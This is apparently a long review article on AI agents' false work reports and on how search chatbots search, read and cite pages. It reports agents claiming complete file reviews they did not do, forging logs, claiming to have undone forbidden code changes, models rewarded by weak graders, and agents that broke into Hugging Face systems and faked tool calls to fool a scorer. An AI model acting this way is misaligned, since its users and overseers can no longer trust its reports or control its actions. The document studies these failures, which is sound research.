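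Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models collections of files to review. One task was to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. The file-reading tools worked, all the files fitted into each model's context, and the commercial models ran in their makers' own software. The researchers checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one line unique to it.

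The agent was instructed to explain how it carried out the review. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, it left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and admitted to them in 19.6%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
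|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it hadn't opened, so a test that counted only false statements would greatly overstate its honesty. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

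These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favourable to Claude models.

Complaints from users confirm that such claims also occur outside tests, but not how often. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 safety failures that users of coding agents reported on GitHub. In 86 of these, an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53, an agent forged evidence, such as a log. One agent changed existing code after a developer had forbidden it to. It then claimed to have undone the changes and reported that a comparison of the files showed no changes, although they were still there.

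Sometimes the tools run properly and only the conclusion is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it examined (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the person who asked for it never received it. Every test result was real, and nobody could have found the mistake from a log of the tests alone.

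Developers now report on this behaviour in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents, other agents it puts to work, without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists exaggerated claims of success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

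A card that Anthropic published in September 2026 describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This finding isn't about tools, but it is another sign that honesty doesn't improve with every release.

### Why models claim tool use that did not happen

The simplest explanation is that models imitate their training text, which often shows a program's output below the program. This fits the invented check for a share-price tool and fits the 2023–24 logs well, including the high rate of corrections for pictures, which have no equivalent in text. But all language models learn from such texts, so imitation alone can't explain why rates differ so much between models in the same harness.

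Later training may account for some of that difference. Smyth and colleagues suggest that developers reward models for appearing to finish a task because their graders cannot always tell whether the task was finished. They report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Gurram found that a simple text-matching check accepted 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers in ordinary runs, while a strict comparison with the logs accepted 5.6%. Training a model on the text-matching score would have rewarded it for inventing results.

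Yin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training matters, though only for a small model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve tasks with tools through reinforcement learning and tested it at regular intervals. As its task scores rose, it invented or misused tools more often. This also happened when they trained it only on school mathematics problems, without tools.

The mathematics result fits poorly with the idea that models learn to deceive weak graders, because answers to such problems are easy to check. A better explanation may be that every problem had an answer, so the model never gained anything by declining. Smyth and colleagues describe a related possibility. If a model always does the work it reports during training, it never learns the difference between doing the work and reporting it. The difference appears only later, when a task is long enough that reporting the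 work takes much less effort than doing it. They did not test either explanation.

Yin and colleagues also compared models with reasoning on and off. For Qwen3-8B with no tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four replies out of 296. With an irrelevant tool attached, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

Training can also reduce the problem, but results so far are mixed. Yin and colleagues lowered the rate by training a model to prefer honest replies, but the model became noticeably less useful. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview suggests that developers can teach a model to recognise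 a missing tool, but recognising unfinished work may be a separate skill.

The third explanation, harness design, accounts for most of the fabrications in Gurram's study and is the easiest cause to remove. It can't explain the file reviews, because there the harness ran every call the agents made and the agents stopped too early.

### Lie, role play or indifference?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that these replies, which people often call lies, are better described as bullshit, because language models are not designed to track the truth. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something they believe to be false in order to deceive someone. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider this minimal description safe even if a model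 has no intentions. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT also misleads people about its aims, since its makers designed it to seem concerned with truth.

A user in the 2023–24 logs asked the model to call a random function to choose moves in a chess-like game, and it reported that "the random function returned the number 3". When the user kept asking whether a real function was involved, the model replied that its numbers had been "purely hypothetical examples". Both replies can also be described as role play, in Shanahan and colleagues' sense. The model first played a program with a random function, and then someone explaining an example. That doesn't make the first reply harmless, because this user wanted to know whether the numbers were real, whereas Degrave had asked for role play when he set up his imaginary terminal.

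If a model is indifferent to the truth, the facts should make little difference to what it reports. The file reviews partly support this prediction. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, even though their context included a record of which files they had opened. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reported tool failures honestly when the tool returned an explicit error. Its reports did depend on the facts when its context stated them plainly, so complete indifference is too strong a description.

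The case that looks most like lying comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluation group METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with them. Indifference doesn't explain this well, because there is little point in faking a record unless someone will believe it.

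Most studies of fabricated results do not address intent. Al Hasan and Biswas use the word "deception" only for a pattern in an agent's output, and Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's reports with its log. Their counts would be the same whether the false reports were lies, role play or indifference.

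## When does a chatbot with web search actually search and read?

A *search product*, a chat system that can retrieve web pages and cite them in its answers, can run a real search and still mislead users. It can read very little of what comes back and link to a real page that doesn't support the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from August 2026. They gave the date to GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search and replied that he was, with a link to PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, five months earlier.

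### From question to citation

A search product takes several steps to get from a question to a cited answer, and in most of them the model can rely on its memory instead of the web.

| Step | The PayPal question | How memory can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Luna searched | The model answers from its weights alone |
| Write the query | It searched PayPal's site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership" | An outdated fact shapes the query |
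| Receive a list of results | 18 results came back | Old pages in the list agree with the model's memory |
| Open pages | Luna opened none | The model fills in what the list leaves out |
| Draft the answer | Luna confirmed the claim | A remembered fact wins over a retrieved one |
| Attach citations | Luna linked to an outdated article | The model links a remembered fact to a page with similar words |

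OpenAI's developer guide to web search lists searching, opening a page and finding text in a page as separate actions. A search alone gives the model little more than titles, addresses and *snippets*, which are short extracts from the pages found. Users can't tell from a link under the answer whether the model opened the page.

Even the full log of the PayPal question doesn't show whether the wrong answer came from Luna's memory, the search results or the name in the question. Luna's training data ended in February 2026, before Lores took over, and the article Luna linked to was also out of date.

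### The decision to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, the magazine WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why this had happened. It also asked Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers.

Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity described Maduro as president only "as of late 2025", yet it also replied that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", which sounds like the result of checking the news. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make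 the mistake of denying the invasion.

WIRED attributed the errors to the chatbots' *knowledge cutoffs*, the dates at which their training data end (September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used). In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University argues that the cutoff can't fully explain the errors. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably unchanged. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches, and considers this a product defect.

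Searches take time and computing power, so products use automated *routing* to decide which questions need a search. Companies do not disclose how their routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources, which could have led to an answer from old data.

The Tow Center's evidence comes from one repeated question, and there was far more news coverage by 5 January. The published reports also don't include a log confirming that ChatGPT ran no search on 3 January. But two other chatbots had the news that morning, so it was already possible to find. That ChatGPT doesn't reliably search when it should explains the case better than old training data alone.

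WIRED's question was probably also hard to recognize as one that needed a search. A question about who is "currently" president signals that the answer may have changed, whereas WIRED's question assumed an event that was missing from the training data, which can look like a false premise. A model that relies on its memory to judge whether a question is reasonable may reject exactly the questions on which its memory is out of date.

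Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured how often models search when they have to. The latest version of the study reports tests from August 2026 on four OpenAI and Anthropic models. Kale gave them 288 questions, such as who now runs a certain company, whose answers had changed after the models' training. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of these questions, and never answered correctly when they didn't search. Their accuracy was therefore

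$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{search})$$

GPT-5 searched for 92.1% of the questions and answered 71.4% correctly, so it was right about 78% of the time when it searched. Most of its errors came after it decided to search, and searching every time with the same success would have raised its accuracy by only about six percentage points.

Kale had two annotators examine a sample of these later errors. For GPT-5-mini, they blamed 44.6% on a badly written query and another 44.6% on outdated or otherwise unsuitable sources. In the remaining 10.8%, the model had found the right information but failed to use it.

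Kale also wrote a program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. With it, the four models answered 85.3% to 90.9% of the questions correctly. This shows that the answers were easy to find, and that snippets can be enough for simple questions about well-known changes. Kale warns that this was not a controlled comparison of search quality, since the two set-ups differ in several ways.

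Chatbots may search far less often for some kinds of question than for others. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that ChatGPT searched when answering 18 of 23 commercial questions but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small and comes from a company that tracks how often chatbots mention brands, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Making a model search every time can cause other errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones.

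### Answering without opening a page

Walters and colleagues tested what models do with their search results. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as athletes' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so stale answers are easy to recognise.

In the first test, Luna used OpenAI's own web search. An *episode* is one attempt at one prompt. Luna searched in all 1,747 episodes but opened no page in 53.6% of them.

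Live results change over time and differ between products, so a second test used frozen results:

1. For each fact, the researchers ran one search and saved a list of ten results with their titles, addresses and snippets.
2. They checked that the list included the page with the correct answer and inserted it if necessary, as they did in 62 of 223 lists.
3. Every model received the same list for that fact, whatever query it wrote, and could open saved copies of pages.

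The query had no effect and the right page was always on the list, so the test isolated how models used their search results. In one task, models judged the accuracy of a claim that contained either the current or the outdated value.

| Model | Episodes with no page opened | Claims judged correctly without search | Claims judged correctly with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 51.0% | 93.1% |
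| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 52.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 54.6% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 53.6% | 93.8% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 58.4% | 85.4% |

Search raised each model's accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Without it, the models were about as accurate as a coin toss. These figures leave out replies in which a model declined to judge the claim.

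The share of episodes in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. This share also depends on the search tool. Luna opened pages much more often with the frozen results than with OpenAI's own search, although the two sets of prompts were not exactly the same.

Answers based only on snippets failed more often. The next table combines all seven rows above and all types of prompt. Walters and colleagues call a citation *unfaithful* when the cited page contradicts the answer.

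| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Answers with an unfaithful citation | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Part of this gap may come from differences between the models. For example, qwen3-8b is the smallest model in the test and opened the fewest pages, so its errors strongly affect the first column.

A further experiment gives better evidence that reading matters. Three models judged 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to use the list of search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the prompt included the athlete's Wikipedia page, the model accepted none. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8.

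The snippets help explain why sports questions went badly. For 72% of the athletes, at least one snippet named the current club, but for 70%, at least one named the old club. A model that reads only the snippets may therefore find both clubs named and have to choose between them. For changes to drug labels, only 8% of the result lists had the new information in a snippet, so a model usually had to open a page to find it.

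A model can open the right page and still not use it. Walters and colleagues gave three models a set of statements about an athlete, one of which named the old club, followed by the athlete's current Wikipedia page. They then estimated which club each layer of the model favoured. When qwen3-8b failed, the first of the upper layers favoured the new club, but the final layers favoured the old one. Because the prompt itself named the old club, the page conflicted with a false statement as well as with the model's memory. The researchers did not alter the model's internal numbers to test whether this conflict causes the wrong answer.

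Ordinary users may see more errors than the study found, because most of its prompts required a fixed final line such as "ACCURATE" or "CANNOT VERIFY". In a check without search, requiring this line lowered the rate at which Luna accepted false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose.

### Pages visited and pages cited

The links in an answer may cover only some of the pages that the product retrieved. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the pages visited with the pages cited in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where users put the same question to two models. The researchers counted a page as visited if it appeared in the model's search log, and as cited if the answer also linked to it.

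| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no page cited | 25% | 92% | 11% |

All of these models had search available, but 15.6% of their answers had no visited page in the log. Those answers could have come entirely from memory.

"Visited" can overstate what the model did, because a page can appear in a search log without the model opening it. Luna opened none of the pages in its results for the PayPal question, but they would count as visited by this measure.

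A log can also omit pages. GPT-4o seems to have cited almost everything it visited, but 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed most of the uncited pages from the logs. If so, GPT-4o's apparently good record is weak evidence of how fully it cites what it visits, and some answers with an empty log may have involved a search. According to OpenAI's current guide, developers can get a complete list of the addresses retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations.

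Strauss and colleagues describe the gap between visited and cited pages as exploitation of the websites. This description depends on their assumption that every page in a log was relevant to the answer. But a model may retrieve ten pages and find only four useful, in which case there is no reason to cite the other six.

The gap depends on how developers build the product. When two models answered the same question, each additional page in a model's log was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 additional citations. Versions of Sonar were at both ends of this range, so differences between companies don't fully explain it.

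Later in 2025, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recorded what users saw in their browsers and found no cited website in 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's. The Gemini figure is much lower than the 92% in the LMArena data, but the versions and the way of accessing them were different. The study looked only at displayed citations, so its figures don't show how often the products searched.

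### Citations added after the fact

A chatbot can link to a page that fully supports its answer even though the answer came from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the page supports the answer, and *faithful* only if the page also influenced the answer. For example, if a model says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that states this, the citation is correct. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a page that agrees, the citation is still correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*. Walters and colleagues use "unfaithful" differently, for a page that contradicts the answer.

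Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for pages to support it, so those pages can't have influenced the answer. Others give the model the pages first and have it write the citations as part of the answer. In that case, the order of the steps doesn't show whether the model used the pages.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it a question and five documents, took a short phrase from its answer, added the phrase to a document that didn't support the answer, and ran the model again. They reasoned that a faithful model should ignore the addition.

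The phrase appeared again in 63% to 70% of answers, and the test counted only those. In them, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it came from an unrelated question.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

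When Khan and Bhuyan planted a phrase in a document that the model had already cited for another statement, the answer cited that document 79% to 90% of the time. In the control, which left out the phrase, the answer cited the document every time, because they had selected only documents that the model cited. The earlier figure of 55% for Command R+ may therefore include citations that had nothing to do with the added phrase.

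The control rate was zero for relevant but uncited documents. Planting the phrase in these documents led to their being cited for 9% to 15% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models, phrases and scoring rules, so the lower rates don't show that newer systems cite more faithfully.

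Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the document contains the phrase, a model that cites it may instead just be following the instruction to answer from the documents. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have learned Ledger's name from the first article and chosen its citation separately. The test does show that a few matching words can determine which document a model cites.

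A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes too, as it should if it depends on that document. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition of a faithful citation, but did not test it in their experiment.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse. But all three had to work from a fixed set of passages, and they might behave differently when they can run their own searches.

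*Deep research* systems, which write long reports with citations, have more steps at which a statement can stop matching its source or lose its citation. Several agents search, take notes and pass them to an *orchestrator*, the agent that writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's output with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages contained mistakes, compared with 62.0% of sentences that summarised several search results. The paper traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

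These figures come from 20 research tasks and an automatic judge that agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original extracts instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes produced an increase of about 5% in the share of claims supported by their citations.

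## How often do citations in search products fail?

A citation in a search product can fail in four ways. The link may be an *invented URL*, a web address that appears never to have existed, or a *stale URL*, which once worked but no longer does. If the page opens, it may not contain what the answer attributes to it, which is a failure of *citation fidelity*. Or it may contain the claim but be an unsuitable source, such as a fitness company's blog cited for medical advice.

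The table gives an example of each. The Grok example comes from CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which reports a test from early 2025. The others come from *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

| Failure | Example | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented URL | Grok 3 correctly identified news articles but often linked to made-up addresses | The address does not open and no web archive has a copy |
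| Stale URL | GPT-5 cited a US government climate report on a site that closed in June 2025 | The address does not open but an archive has a copy |
| Unsupported claim | Perplexity's Sonar cited a probiotics blog for claims about contaminated water that the page does not make | A person or a model compares the sentence with the page |
| Unsuitable source | Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog on the risks of exercise after giving blood | A person or a model judges the type of source against the subject |

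### What the rates count

Two studies of the same answers can report very different rates if they use different measures. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, six of which have one citation each, and five of the six cited pages fully support their statements. *Citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statement, is then 5 in 6, or 83%. *Citation recall*, the share of statements that their citations fully support, is 5 in 10, or 50%.

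Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports a study by Nelson Liu and colleagues in which paid workers checked how Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat answered 1,450 queries. About 75% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision), and about 50% of statements were fully supported by their citations (recall). The products did well when they could copy from a single page and worse when they had to combine several. The most fluent statements were less likely to be supported than clumsy ones.

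The Tow Center's February 2025 test produced a much higher failure rate because it used a different task. Researchers gave eight products excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

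CJR acknowledges that few people use chatbots in this way. In the test, these products often failed at a task that a search engine does easily, and they seldom indicated that they had failed. The test did not measure what share of citations in ordinary answers were wrong, and the products have changed a lot since then.

### Addresses that do not open

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch concentrate on broken links. They took existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from ten models, all from 2024 or 2025. Software requested each of the 23,269 addresses in these answers. When a request failed, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed an address with an archived copy as stale and one without as invented:

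$$\text{invented} = \text{does not open} - \text{stale}$$

| Model | Addresses | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
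| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But 73% of the deep research addresses came from Google's Gemini agent, so the 10.7% mostly reflects one product. That agent cited about 113 addresses per report, of which about 15 were invented, and its rate of invention was almost three times that of the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than any other OpenAI model in the test.

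The researchers suggest that an agent may blend parts of several real web addresses into a new one as it combines its notes. OpenAI may prevent this by limiting its agent to addresses the agent has visited. The researchers could not check either explanation because the companies don't publish how their systems work.

#### Are these minimum rates?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as conservative lower bounds. This is doubtful, because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages. If such a page disappears, the method counts its address as invented. They concede this in a footnote but conclude that the method's errors mostly lead to undercounting.

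The size of this error depends on the archive's gaps. If the archive lacks a share $u$ of the real pages that have disappeared, the corrected rate is

$$\text{truly invented} = \text{measured invented} - \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{measured stale}$$

If the archive lacked 20% of the vanished pages ($u = 20\%$), the rate for Gemini's agent would fall only from 13.3% to 12.0%, but the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%. OpenAI's agent might have invented no addresses if the archive lacked 35% of the vanished pages, and the two Claude models might have invented none if it lacked about 38%. For Gemini's agent, the archive would have to lack 72%. Gaps in the archive could therefore explain the lowest rates in the table, but they are unlikely to explain the high rate for Gemini's agent.

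The correction changes nothing for the four OpenAI models with no stale addresses. About 109 of their addresses did not open, and the archive had no copies of them. If these had been real pages that later disappeared, the archive would almost certainly have had copies of some.

Other errors affect the 3–13% estimate in both directions. The method counts an address as broken if the connection fails, but in a later check with a real browser, about half of these addresses belonged to working sites. Some websites respond to a nonexistent address with their homepage and a code that signals success, so an invented address can count as working. The method also leaves out sites that blocked the researchers' software, but nearly all of those were live, so this hides few broken links.

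In a second test, 8.2% of 168,021 web addresses from three newer models did not open. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. The researchers took these addresses from the records of the companies' search tools, not from the text of the answers, so the results are better evidence of outdated search indexes than of models inventing addresses.

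Stale links are also common in work written by people. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which more than 70% of the web links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the material originally cited.

#### Checking the links before answering

Software can detect a broken link without understanding the page, so this failure is the easiest to reduce. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that requests an address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. Three models used it to check and replace their citations while answering 435 questions. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

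These final rates leave out the 10–20% of addresses that urlhealth could not classify, often because a site blocked it or asked for payment. In the browser check, 8.5% to 13.5% of such addresses were dead, depending on the model. If the same proportions applied here, the final rates would be roughly 1.5% to 3%. The paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely invented, which seems to contradict the 0.6%. The higher figure may include addresses that the model proposed and then dropped.

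The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5% still did not work. The experiment also did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could pass the check by swapping a dead link for any page that opens.

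Broken links can make studies of citation fidelity look too favourable. In the collection of answers that Rao and colleagues used, an earlier test had found that 78% of the citations by OpenAI's agent were accurate, assuming that the pages could be opened. Since 10.1% of the agent's addresses did not open, the share of all its citations that both worked and supported the claim may have been closer to

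$$0.899 \times 0.78 \approx 70\%$$

### Real pages, poor evidence

The largest study of fidelity and suitability uses CiteTrace, a collection that Seo and colleagues built in spring 2026. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, and then downloaded the cited pages. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 761,495 citations in three ways:

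- **Fidelity.** It compared the citing text with the page and gave a score from 1 (the claim is not there) to 5 (the page supports it).
- **Suitability.** It identified the page's subject and type, and a fixed table supplied the score. A forum scores 5 for programming but 1 for medicine, where official bodies and research papers score 5.
- **Purpose.** It classified what the user wanted and what the page was for, and a second table scored the match. An advertisement scores 1 for a factual question.

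Scores of 1 or 2 counted as failures. On this basis, 30.6% of citations did not support the claim, 27.1% came from unsuitable sources and 5.1% had the wrong purpose. The overlaps that Seo and colleagues report imply that about 53% of citations failed at least one of the three tests.

| Model | Unsupported | Unsuitable | Answers with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
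| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 89.7% |

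An answer can be right even if its citations fail. All ten models reached the same conclusion about the amount of vitamin A in fish oil, but the share of citations that failed the fidelity test ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

#### The trade-off between fidelity and suitability

In the table, models with fewer unsupported claims generally cite more unsuitable sources. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 11.8% and 34.5%. Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to each company's search system, because models from the same company choose similar sources. Reasoning almost halved unsupported citations in Perplexity's two models but hardly changed their choice of sources. It made little difference to Grok.

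Differences between companies reportedly explain 88–96% of the variation in models' average citation quality. But the choice of model accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between individual citations, so users can infer little about a particular link from which company made the product.

Part of the trade-off may come from how the researchers collected the sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation mark, so a page may have had to support a sentence the model had not linked to it. For Anthropic, they used a field named cited_text, which appears to contain an extract from the source instead of the model's own words. In the blood donation example, the sentence presented as part of the answer matches the blog almost word for word. If the field works this way, the test compared Claude's sources with themselves, and Claude's low rates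 of unsupported claims mean very little.

The trade-off doesn't depend on Claude, however. Among the other eight models, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is about −0.9, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites. But those eight models come from only four companies, which is a small sample for a general rule.

Official sources may also be harder to cite in a way that passes the fidelity test. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control for the claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge gave this the lowest score because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

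$$1 - \frac{921{,}000}{146{,}600{,}000} \approx 99.4\%$$

GPT-5 should have said that it calculated the figure, but a reader could check it from the page. Blogs often state their advice in a sentence that a model can paraphrase, while a model has to interpret official statistics or calculate from them.

#### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers compared their judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 200 examples for each type of classification. On fidelity, the verdicts matched 90.5% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the high failure rates. The test can't rule out problems with the sentences that the researchers extracted, because it used those same sentences.

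The suitability scores are cruder, because they rate types of page rather than individual pages. A medical blog scores 1 whether a leading doctor or a supplement seller wrote it. The judge also labelled the fitness app's blog as an individual's blog, although corporate blogs count as company pages under the study's instructions. The mistake did not affect the result, because both types fail in medicine, but it would have in finance or programming, where company pages pass and individuals' blogs fail.

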